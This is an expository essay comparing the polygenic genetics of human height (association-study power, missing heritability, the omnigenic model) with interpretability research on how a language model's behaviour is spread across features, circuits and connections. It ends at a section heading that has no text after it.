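A study of *N* people can estimate *β* only with some error, and the standard error is roughly 1/√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*N*). If we divide the true effect by this standard error, we get √(*Nq*²), which is the number of standard errors by which the variant should stand out from zero. The usual threshold for a genome-wide study is a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in twenty divided by a million tests, and a variant has to stand out by about 5.45 standard errors to pass it. Chance pushes the estimate above its true value about as often as below it. A study therefore has an even chance of detecting the variant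 when √(*Nq*²) = 5.45, which gives

*N* ≈ 30 / *q*²

The table shows what this means for variants of three strengths. The effects in millimetres are based on a variant that half of all copies carry and a standard deviation in height of 6.5 cm.

| Share of variance explained (*q*²) | Effect of each copy | People needed for an even chance | Variants needed to explain 1% of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
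| 0.1% | 2.9 mm | 30,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.9 mm | 300,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 mm | 3,000,000 | 1,000 |

Each row requires ten times as many people as the one above, and each variant found explains a tenth as much of the variance. If a trait had exactly the numbers of variants in the last column, a study of 30,000 people would find about 5 of the 10 strongest, and those 5 would explain 0.5 percent of the variance. With 300,000 people, researchers would find all 10 and about half of the next 100, for a total of 60 variants explaining 1.5 percent. With 3 million, they would find about 610 variants explaining 2.5 percent. The number of variants found rises roughly in proportion to the number of people, but going from 1.5 to 2.5 percent takes ten times as many additional people as going from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Height has many more variants than this, in different proportions, but studies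 of it have followed the same general pattern.

The rule agrees well with the real studies. The geneticist David Goldstein calculated in 2009 that a sample of 34,000 people had a 10 percent chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.05 percent of the variance. Under the rule, such a variant should stand out by 4.1 standard errors and have about a 9 percent chance of reaching the threshold of 5.45. The 12,111 variants from 2022 each explain 0.0033 percent of the variance on average, so an even chance of detecting a variant of that size requires around 900,000 people.

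Rare variants have the same problem, even when their effects are large. A variant that adds 1.5 cm to height but appears in only one in a thousand copies of the genome explains about 0.01 percent of the variance, because so few people carry it. Detecting it takes almost 300,000 people, about as many as detecting a common variant that adds less than a millimetre.

Returns therefore fall for any trait with a few stronger variants and very many weaker ones, because researchers find the stronger ones first. They must also eventually fall for every trait, since genetic prediction can't explain more of the variance than the heritability. This happens however good the research is, but it applies only to predicting traits and cataloguing variants, and geneticists disagreed early on about whether those were the right things to measure.

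### Would pointing at everything point at nothing?

In April 2009 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed opposing articles on the value of association studies. In *Common Genetic Variation and Human Traits*, Goldstein (2009) accepted that the associations were real but questioned whether they mattered. Siblings of people with type 2 diabetes had three times the general population's risk of the disease, but the strongest variant known at the time accounted for only a 1.02-fold increase. The variants ranked below it contributed much less.

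For height, Goldstein fitted a curve to the effects of the 20 variants in a recent study and extended it to undiscovered variants. By this estimate, explaining 80 percent of the variance would take about 93,000 variants. If so many variants were spread over the genome, most genes would be "height genes", and a list of them would tell biologists very little about growth. In his words, "in pointing at everything, genetics would point at nothing". He saw little reason to scan ever larger groups once the first several thousand people had revealed the strongest common variants. He wanted researchers to turn to rarer variants with larger effects, which he thought accounted for most of the heritability. A news report at the time, *Are we there yet ask geneticists of disease prediction*, summarised his view as a forecast of "diminishing returns", although he did not use that phrase in the article.

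The estimate of 93,000 variants was much less secure than the argument. It depends almost entirely on the minimum effect in Goldstein's curve, which levels off at 0.0008 percent per variant (93,000 times 0.0008 percent is 74 percent). The 20 strongest variants are a poor guide to how weak the weakest ones are. Goldstein also gave a more cautious calculation, in which every undiscovered variant explained 0.05 percent and about 1,500 would be enough. The number for height has turned out to lie between the two estimates, with 12,111 variants explaining half of the heritability.

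Joel Hirschhorn, a geneticist who later helped lead several of the big height studies, replied in *Genomewide Association Studies* (2009) that critics had mistaken the purpose of this research. He said its main goal was to find the biological pathways behind a trait, meaning groups of genes and proteins that work together, and that it could succeed even if nobody could predict anyone's risk. His best evidence came from statins, which lower cholesterol a great deal even though common variants in or near the genes they act on each explain less than 1 percent of the variance in cholesterol. These associations are weak because the variants change the genes only slightly, so a drug that acts on the same genes more strongly can still have a large effect.

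He also pointed out that the studies repeatedly found genes biologists already knew to be relevant. Of 23 regions associated with blood lipids, 11 contained genes for key proteins in lipid metabolism. This made the unexpected findings more credible. Studies of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, had unexpectedly implicated autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts. Researchers were already looking for treatments based on that link.

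Goldstein had anticipated the point about drugs, agreeing that a variant with a small effect could lead researchers to an important gene, but only if the number of genes stayed manageable. The main question was therefore whether the thousands of weak variants would cluster around particular genes and processes or be spread so evenly that no gene or process stood out.

Hirschhorn ended with a bet that by the autumn of 2012 association studies would have produced "important new biologic insights" for at least four common diseases or traits, with work on treatments "well under way". He was imitating an earlier bet with Francis Collins, whose opponent predicted in 2005 that no more than three new common variants would be reliably linked to common diseases by late 2008. Collins won by more than 200. Anyone could settle that bet by counting variants, but the outcome of Hirschhorn's depended on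 what people would accept as an important insight.

### What larger samples did for genes and pathways

The height studies later made it possible to test whether explanatory returns diminish as samples grow. Yengo and colleagues re-analysed three earlier studies and divided their own data into smaller sets, which gave them seven samples of between 130,000 and 5.3 million people. They then compared several measures across these samples.

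| Measure | What happened in larger samples |
| --- | --- |
| Number of variants | Rose almost in proportion to the number of people |
| Number of separate regions | Rose more slowly above about 2.5 million people |
| Prediction | Slowed more clearly than the number of regions |
| Genes prioritised with the help of gene-activity data | Levelled off above 4 million |
| Known skeletal-growth genes near a variant, beyond the number expected by chance | Levelled off above 1.5 million |
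| Broad groups of related genes and pathways | Much the same at every sample size |

Increasing the sample from 2.5 million to 4 million people of European ancestry raised the number of variants identified from 7,020 to 9,863, but it improved prediction by less than 2.7 percentage points and revealed no new broad groups of genes. About 250,000 people had been enough to identify the known groups.

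Hirschhorn was right that the variants would cluster. The 12,111 variants lie in 7,209 segments that make up about 21 percent of the genome. These segments account for practically all the variance in height that common variants explain in Europeans, and for more than 90 percent of it in the other groups studied. Segments around randomly drawn variants with similar properties accounted for only about 27 percent of this variance. The height variants were also especially dense near genes in which severe mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. Lango Allen and colleagues had seen the same tendency in 2010 with far fewer people. Their 180 regions contained 21 such genes, while comparable sets of regions typically contained 8.

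Goldstein was wrong about which variants explain most of the heritability, since common variants account for more of the differences in height than rare ones do. But he has a better case that larger samples were not worth it, at least for understanding biology. If a quarter of a million people were enough to show which broad processes matter for height, the next 5 million added little on that question.

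That conclusion holds only for broad groups. The consortium applied identical methods to its 2010 data, from about 130,000 people, and its 2014 data, from 253,000, and found about three times as many specific pathways and five times as many likely genes in the larger dataset. Some of the pathways, such as the signalling system that cells use to respond to fibroblast growth factors, had not stood out before. A biologist looking for a drug target needs this detail, which continued to accumulate after the broad groups were known. These pathways and genes are still only candidates, however. A pathway method can show that genes for cartilage turn up more often than expected by chance, but it can't show what any particular variant does to cartilage.

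### The missing heritability

When the first studies explained 5 percent of the variance in a trait with a heritability of 80 percent, geneticists wanted to know what accounted for the rest of the heritability. *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio et al., 2009), whose co-authors included both Collins and Goldstein, is the standard treatment of the problem and lists several possible explanations. There might be many more common variants with effects too weak to detect. Rare variants might have larger effects, but the tests of the time mostly missed them because they read selected letters of DNA rather than the whole sequence. The same tests were bad at detecting deletions, duplications and other changes to longer stretches of DNA. Genes might also have a larger effect in combination than the sum of their separate effects. Or the heritability estimates might be too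 high, because relatives share environments as well as genes.

Much of the heritability came from common variants that were individually too weak to detect. In *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height*, Yang and colleagues (2010) showed this without identifying any of those variants. They studied several thousand people who were not closely related. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more variants than others by chance, and the researchers measured how much more alike in height those pairs were. From this they calculated that common variants together explained about 45 percent of the variance in height. Twelve years later, Yengo and colleagues had identified individual variants that accounted for nearly all of that share.

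Whole-genome sequencing, which reads as much of the genome as it can and so also detects rare variants, has since closed most of the remaining gap. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein and colleagues (2025) used the full sequences of about 350,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical research database, to study 34 traits and diseases. On average, the sequences captured about 88 percent of the heritability expected from studies of relatives. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points of this and rare variants for 20. For 15 of the traits, they found no statistically significant gap. The results varied considerably between traits, and the sample consisted of people of European ancestry, but much less heritability is missing than in 2009.

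The 88 percent figure means that differences in measured DNA go along with most of the heritable differences between people. Researchers calculated it with a refined version of the method that Yang and colleagues used, which doesn't require knowing which variants are responsible or what they do. In principle, geneticists could account for all of a trait's heritability without knowing how any of it comes about.

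The sociologist Christopher Jencks gave a well-known example of how little a genetic association can reveal about the cause of a trait. If a society refused to send red-haired children to school, the variants for red hair would be associated with illiteracy. The association would be real, hold up in new samples, and count towards the heritability of reading ability. But studying the biochemistry of the brain would never explain it, because the cause would be the school system's exclusion of red-haired children.

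DNA presumably does affect height mostly through the body, but how it does so is still hard to trace. Up to 31 percent of the variants that Yengo and colleagues found are more than 50,000 letters away from any gene. Many variants probably act through enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. The genome contains hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, according to Quanta Magazine, and some control a gene millions of letters away, with other genes in between. An enhancer can also matter in one type of cell but not in another. Researchers who find a variant may therefore not know which gene to study, or in which cells.

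The gene *ACAN*, which codes for a protein in cartilage, is one of the most favourable cases. Mutations in it cause short stature, so it clearly affects height, and 25 separate height variants lie near it, within 100,000 letters of one another. Biologists have found several ways in which common variation around *ACAN* affects height. Some variants change the protein, others affect enhancers, and others change the number of repeats in a stretch of DNA. These findings partly explain the gene's effect on height, and they required laboratory work and knowledge of rare disorders as well as large samples. Few of the 7,209 segments have a comparable explanation. Yengo and colleagues describe identifying the responsible genes and mechanisms as "a key bottleneck".

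### The gloomy prospect

The psychologist Eric Turkheimer gave a reason to doubt that working through the list would eventually reveal the mechanisms in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), before the first draft of the genome was published. He borrowed the term *gloomy prospect* from Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels, who had used it for the possibility that siblings turn out differently because of countless accidental experiences that follow no pattern. No one could build a science of such causes, even though each of them is real. Turkheimer thought the gloomy prospect was largely true, and that it applied to genes as well as experiences.

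Turkheimer thinks researchers were certain to find correlations between genes and behaviour, and that the open question was whether these small correlations would add up to a coherent account of development. Twin studies find that divorce, for example, is moderately heritable, so a large enough association study would find variants for it. Those variants might affect impulsiveness, income, looks, drinking or religious feeling, each in some people and some circumstances. The study would be a success by the standards of the catalogue and might even improve prediction, but hardly anyone expects it to lead to a biological theory of divorce.

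The height results count against the gloomy prospect as a general claim about genetics. Height variants point towards cartilage, growth hormone and bone development, as we would expect if many small correlations could together help explain a trait. The prospect looks more serious for behaviour. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) compared siblings with each other and found that genetic associations with educational attainment weakened a great deal, while those with height barely changed. Siblings have the same parents, so comparing them removes much of the influence of family background. Part of the association earlier studies had found with education must therefore have come from differences between families.

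### Core and peripheral genes

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*, offered a biological explanation for why so many variants each have a small effect. They estimated that more than 60 percent of common variants were associated with height, either because they affected it themselves or because people tend to inherit them along with a nearby variant that did. In their *omnigenic* model (from the Latin for "all"), a trait has a limited number of *core genes*, which affect it directly, and a huge number of *peripheral genes*, which affect it only by influencing the core ones. Genes in a cell regulate each other through dense networks, so almost any gene that is active in the relevant cells will have a slight influence on the core genes.

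Peripheral genes could together explain more of a trait's variance than core genes, even if each explains far less. In an invented example, 100 core genes explain 0.1 percent of the variance each, and 10,000 peripheral genes explain 0.007 percent each. The core genes then account for 10 percent of the variance and the peripheral genes for 70 percent. A large association study would mostly find peripheral genes. A biologist who spent three years studying one of them might learn that it has a role in general protein recycling, that its variant makes recycling slightly less efficient, and that this makes a core gene slightly less active. Even if all of this were correct, the biologist would have learned much more about how cells work than about the trait.

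If the model is right, the catalogue of variants can keep growing without improving the explanation, because most of the additional variants point to peripheral genes. But the model also implies that a fairly short explanation exists. Someone who identified the 100 core genes and what they do would understand the trait in the sense most people care about, even though 70 percent of the variance came from elsewhere. In a follow-up, *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (2019), Liu, Li and Pritchard worked out the model's mathematics. They argued that most of the heritable variation in a typical gene's activity comes from variants far from that gene, as the model requires.

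The main objection is that there may be no such core. In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, Wray and colleagues (2018) accepted that common diseases are highly polygenic but saw no good reason to assume that a small set of genes is central to each one. Bodies have many back-up systems, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have it because of different combinations of failures. Wray and colleagues concluded that experiments should not be designed around the search for core genes, and that sorting patients into groups with different underlying problems would be more useful.

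The model is also hard to test. Its proponents define a core gene as one that affects the trait directly rather than through other genes, but biologists would already need to know most of the mechanism to check this for a particular gene. Without that knowledge, they may be tempted to classify genes as core or peripheral by whether their functions seem relevant to the trait.

The height data fit parts of the model. In the study by Yengo and colleagues, variants with larger effects tended to be closer to known skeletal-growth genes, and the weaker ones that only the biggest samples revealed tended to be further away, as one would expect if the strongest effects were near the core. But the change was gradual, with no visible boundary between core and periphery. A literal reading of "all genes" also goes too far, because the genome outside the 7,209 segments contributed almost nothing to the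 effect of common variants. Those segments still make up a fifth of the genome, which is a lot to explain.

Some people find the model encouraging. Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* recalls that Collins once expected about twelve genes for diabetes, and that genetics was full of false findings while researchers hoped to find a few important genes per trait. Once they accepted that there were thousands of causes and measured them all, prediction began to work and improved every year. The essay concludes that other slow-moving sciences should stop looking for a hidden simplicity and learn to manage the complexity. That is a fair account of prediction, but the essay concedes that predicting something is different from knowing what it is. It gives the example of a Martian who can forecast which humans are "wealthy" from their jobs and education without realising that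 wealth means having money.

### Which returns fell, and for which traits

For height, genomics clearly met diminishing returns in prediction, but the catalogue grew almost as fast per participant at 4 million people as it had before. Returns on identifying broad biological processes were high at first and then fell close to zero because a moderately large sample was enough to identify the processes involved, which many people would call a success.

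Returns in understanding mechanisms are harder to judge, since nobody has counted how many traced steps from variant to trait each study made possible. The evidence suggests that returns to extra participants were low all along rather than falling over time. Larger samples helped researchers choose where to look, but tracing the steps depended on other kinds of experiment. New data on how genes work in different cells have not removed the difficulty. In *Philosophy of Biology*, Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026) describe two decades of rapidly growing catalogues of gene function, followed by AI models that show great promise in predicting laboratory measurements, and argue that theory can help biologists with the problems these large datasets raise.

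Other traits differ from height mainly in how their variants are distributed. Some have a few variants with strong effects, and the first small studies of these traits found most of the important ones. According to figures collected by Manolio and colleagues, five regions explained about half of the inherited risk of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Those regions also implicated a part of the immune system that few had suspected. Goldstein made an exception for such traits, and for reactions to drugs. One immune-gene variant provides nearly all the genetic information a person needs before taking the HIV drug abacavir, because more than half of people with the variant have a dangerous reaction, compared with fewer than 5 percent of those without it.

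At the other extreme, some traits are influenced by more variants than height is, and those variants have weaker effects. Yengo and colleagues estimate that mapping inflammatory bowel disease as fully as height would take about 10 million people, schizophrenia 35 million, and body-mass index 50 million. These estimates assume that earlier projections of the traits' relative difficulty are right. Prediction of these traits is still improving relatively quickly as samples grow, but it has further to go before it levels off, and each gain in accuracy requires more people.

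How fast returns fall also depends on what kind of data researchers add. In the height study, adding another 1.5 million people of European ancestry improved prediction by less than 2.7 percentage points for Europeans, and by less than 1.3 points for people of East Asian or African ancestry. Adding about a million people from other populations instead improved prediction across all the groups by more than 3.4 points. Part of the apparent limit of association studies came from continuing to sample the same population.

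## Over how many parts a language model's behaviour is spread

Hendrycks and Hiscott expect a model's outputs to come from huge numbers of weak contributions, as height does. Anyone who wants to check this must first choose a sensible unit to count. Geneticists who count the variants behind a trait don't face this choice, because the letters of DNA are the same units in every study. Interpretability researchers can count neurons, attention heads, features or the connections between them, and a behaviour that looks widely spread in one of these units may look compact in another.

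### Five features in two dimensions

Neurons make poor units mainly because of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to understand completely. One network had to compress the strengths of five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

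In a regular pentagon, the directions of neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart. The network reads a feature's strength by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. If the directions have length 1 and only feature A is present, at strength 1, each reading is the cosine of the angle to A:

| Feature | Angle from A | Reading | Correct value |
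| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| B and E (A's neighbours) | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| C and D | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The network's last step replaces every negative number with zero, which removes the interference at C and D. The 0.31 at B and E is positive, so it remains. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks reduced it by subtracting a small amount from every reading and lengthening the directions to compensate. With directions of length 1.2 and a subtraction of 0.45, for example, A would still read almost exactly 1, and B and E would read 0. But A would read only about 0.27 when it was present at strength 0.5.

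This correction fails when several features are present at once. Suppose A and C both have strength 1 and B, whose direction lies between theirs, is absent. The stored point then lies in the direction of B. With directions of length 1, B reads 0.62 while A and C read only 0.19 each, so the network's output wrongly indicates only B.

Such collisions are rare when the features are rare. In the experiment that produced a regular pentagon, each feature was present 5 percent of the time, so two or more were present together on about 2 percent of inputs. If each had been present half the time, that figure would have been 81 percent. The network can store three more features than it has dimensions, with errors on a few inputs.

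A researcher who watched either of the two stored numbers would see it respond to four or five unrelated features. Geneticists have a similar problem with pleiotropy, where one variant affects several traits. But superposition alone doesn't make a behaviour polygenic. Feature A may involve both numbers, but it is still one feature, and a behaviour that depends only on A has a short explanation for anyone who knows A's direction. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, researchers should count parts in the larger network. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks applies to real ones.

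### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. For a list of activations *h*, it first calculates a strength for each dictionary entry *i*:

*z*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

It then multiplies each entry's direction *d*ᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant list *c*:

*ĥ* = *c* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all the *w*, *b*, *c* and *d*. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, it minimises the average of

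‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

This is the standard formula, except that it multiplies each strength by the length of its direction. Otherwise, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The pentagon shows why this can work. If only A is present, a dictionary with the five correct directions can copy the activations exactly by using A at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. Mixing B and E would also copy them exactly, but each would need a strength of 1.62, for a penalty of 3.24λ, so the penalty favours the correct answer. If A and C are both present, however, the correct answer has a penalty of 2λ, while B alone at strength 0.62 copies the activations just as exactly for a penalty of 0.62λ. The autoencoder then makes the same mistake as the network. It can recover features only if they seldom occur together, which is also what allows the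 network to store them.

### From 4,000 features to 34 million

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model. Its perceptron had 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail. They argued that its typical entry was interpretable, while many of the neurons were not.

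Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues did the same for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with three much larger dictionaries. Many of the entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million word fragments.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Entries for San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
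| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The number of features is therefore closer to 12 million than to the often-quoted 34 million. Fewer than 300 were active on an average word fragment, and together they left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all and name dozens of streets in many parts of the city. The chance that a dictionary included a concept depended strongly on how often the concept appeared in the training text, and passed one half when that frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of live entries. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live entries before it is likely to include a concept that appears once in a billion word fragments. Genetic association studies have a similar problem with variants that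 have weak effects.

The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full catalogue. Anthropic added that completing one with the methods of the time would take vastly more computation than had been used to train the model.

The labels were uncertain too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was almost always about the bridge when strongly active, but that it also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activity has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The two accounts are compatible, because weak activations can be far more numerous than strong ones. According to Templeton and colleagues, strong activations influence the model's answers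 most, so the label describes what the feature does when it matters most, but not everything it does.

### Are the entries really separate parts?

The last column of the table shows *feature splitting*, in which one entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific entries in a larger one. The single San Francisco entry became two and then eleven. The larger dictionaries also had entries for concepts, such as earthquakes, that the smallest seemed to lack, so some of the growth in the catalogue came from finding new concepts. But eleven entries for San Francisco don't show that the model has eleven separate parts for it, any more than 25 height variants near *ACAN* show that 25 genes are involved.

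*Feature absorption*, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described in *A is for Absorption*, is a less visible problem. A dictionary may have an entry that is active on most words starting with the letter S but not on "short", because a separate entry for "short" also represents its first letter.

The training formula encourages this. Suppose the network represents "short" by adding two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for the initial S and one for the meaning. If the dictionary has an entry for each direction, the penalty is 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them reproduces the sum just as exactly at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty for any word common enough to have its own entry. The label "starts with S" would then pass a casual check but still have arbitrary exceptions. If an entry for deception had such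 exceptions, it could miss a common kind of deception that had its own entry.

A thought experiment from an online discussion of sparse autoencoders raises a more basic doubt about whether they find the variables a network uses. In it, a network draws animals. Its first half turns the request "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and length of tail, and its second half draws whatever those numbers describe. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half would probably find entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the second half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. Given suitable numbers, it would draw a unicorn even if none had appeared in training. Researchers could keep adding animals to the catalogue forever, even though they need only the fifty variables to explain the drawing.

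One reply is that language models are less like the animal network than they seem. They can do a huge number of tasks, but only a few at any moment. A model that needed fifty variables for each task wouldn't have enough dimensions to give every variable its own, so it would have to reuse them across tasks. A sparse autoencoder is a reasonable tool for separating those tasks. Because its dictionary has limited space, the autoencoder might also learn fifty entries for drawing rather than a thousand for individual animals.

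An informal experiment supports part of this reply. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and on a copy with random weights. For the random copy, most entries showed no obvious pattern, and the best ones responded to single word fragments. The entries for the trained model looked much better, so they must reflect something the model learned and not only patterns in the text. But what it learned could still be a few continuous variables cut into many pieces.

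The number of live dictionary entries is a weak guide to how many parts a model has, because that number depends on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose. A better test is to pick a behaviour and count the parts it needs.

### The circuit for indirect objects

The most thoroughly studied behaviour of this kind is *indirect object identification*. Given "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. One group of attention heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. At the end of the sentence, another group uses this to steer attention away from "John". A third group, the name movers, then copies the remaining name into the prediction. When the researchers ablated the name movers, backup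 heads took over part of their work.

The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which is a lot for a task that can be described in one sentence. The study didn't try to explain the model's 12 multilayer perceptrons, and it treated each head as a single part, although each has 64 internal channels. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so heads may not be natural parts either.

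Counting heads can also hide how many connections a circuit uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing a circuit for copying repeated text. The common test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, while the stricter test keeps only the connections the search selected. The common test made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate. A circuit with few heads may therefore depend on many connections that nobody has listed.

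*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) provides the closest thing to a polygenic curve for this task. Elimadi trained GPT-2 Small further, and it still picked the right name in over 99 percent of test sentences. He or she then trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the preference for the correct name. Of the 1,612 features active at the relevant words, 48 accounted for half of the total, 193 for 80 percent and 343 for 90 percent. The other 1,269 shared the last 10 percent, which is less than a hundredth of a percent each on average. This distribution resembles a polygenic trait that also has a few dozen stronger variants.

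Elimadi also ranked all 32,491 connections between the model's heads and perceptrons, then kept only the highest-ranked ones and fed the rest activations from sentences with the two names swapped. The next table shows how many connections were needed to restore various shares of the model's normal preference for the right name. The second model had undergone *adversarial training*, which deliberately disturbs the inputs to mislead the model.

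| Share of the preference restored | Connections, ordinary training | Connections, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

For the ordinary model, 1,000 connections were enough to reach 85 percent. Reaching 90 percent took up to 3,000 more, and reaching 95 percent took up to another 12,000, for a total of about half the model's connections. The study tried only certain sizes, so the exact numbers may be lower. A researcher may therefore have to explain half the network to give a nearly complete account of this behaviour, though 3 percent of the connections is enough for a rough one.

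The second model identified indirect objects just as reliably, but reached 95 percent with an eighth of the connections. The long tail therefore depends at least partly on how developers train the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a larger reduction, roughly 16-fold, in models trained to have few connections.

Some of the tail may also come from the search method, which estimates the importance of each connection instead of testing every combination. Researchers disagree about how much. Some suspect that the last few percent of a behaviour really are messy and that better methods won't change this, while others think current methods are just primitive.

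### Tracing a single answer

All these figures are averages over many sentences, and any one answer may need fewer parts. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Sonnet had to complete "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and the researchers turned off each active feature in turn to see which ones made "sad" more likely than "happy". The two most important were a feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness. Several of the most active features mattered less, including one that responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". Activity is therefore a poor measure of importance, and a list of active features overstates how many parts an answer depends on.

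An *attribution graph* extends this to the steps in between. The researchers first build a replacement for the model in which features stand in for the perceptrons' neurons. This requires a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the perceptrons do, not just copy their activations. They then run the replacement on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the final answer. Finally, they remove weak links, group similar features and check the result by intervening on the original model.

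In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their simplest example is a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas. Together with features for naming a capital, these activate features that lead the model to output "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the Texas step, because the swap would not have produced California's capital if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

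The explanation fits in a few lines, but a single box can stand for several features. The researchers chose to combine several into "Texas", for example, so the number of parts in the diagram depends partly on their choices. The replacement model also reproduces the original imperfectly, and the method doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published case studies come from those successes. For the other three quarters, the explanation may be too spread out to follow or may lie in something the method doesn't capture, and we can't tell which from the success rate.

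### Circuit size in larger models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the number of parts over which a model spreads each behaviour does not simply rise with the model's size. If it did, explanatory returns would fall as the industry builds larger models.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied copying in five Pythia models of between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The circuits it found contained 30.9 percent of the connections in the smallest model and only 2.8 percent in the largest, although the model with 1 billion weights did not fit the trend. The largest model's circuit probably still has several times as many connections as the smallest's, because the model has about 60 times as many possible connections, by a rough calculation from the numbers of heads and layers. In *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models represent gender, a circuit of 10,000 connections is less than 1 percent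 of the total in models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model family. Venkatesh removed attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80 percent of a model's performance.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
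| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect objects | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing repeated text | no working circuit | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 or 8 | 1 | 1 |

(The fact-recall row uses only facts that every model in the family knew. Venkatesh gives both figures for the smallest Qwen model.)

Size makes no consistent difference within either family, but the difference between families is large. Venkatesh attributes this gap to Qwen's attention heads, which share some of their calculations in groups of six or seven, so damage to a shared part disrupts the whole group. Many recent models have a similar design, and Venkatesh concludes that they may be easier to analyse than people assume. But the two families also differ in their training data and methods, which the study can't rule out as the cause.

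A more serious difficulty is that removing a few parts can destroy a behaviour that many more parts produce. Cutting one power cable can stop a factory, but the cable doesn't explain how the factory makes cars. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both facts and indirect objects was in the first layer, where it may do something basic that many later steps need. Venkatesh found that removing a randomly chosen head from the middle of the network did no damage. This shows that the critical head matters more than the randomly chosen one, but not that it is specific to either task.

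Genetics has the same distinction. Many genes affect height, but a severe mutation in *ACAN* alone can make someone very short. A biologist who only knocked out genes might conclude that height depends on a handful of them, and one who only ran association studies, that it depends on nearly all of them. Venkatesh's removal counts are closer to the knockouts, and Elimadi's ranking of features is closer to the association studies.

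### How far the polygenic comparison goes

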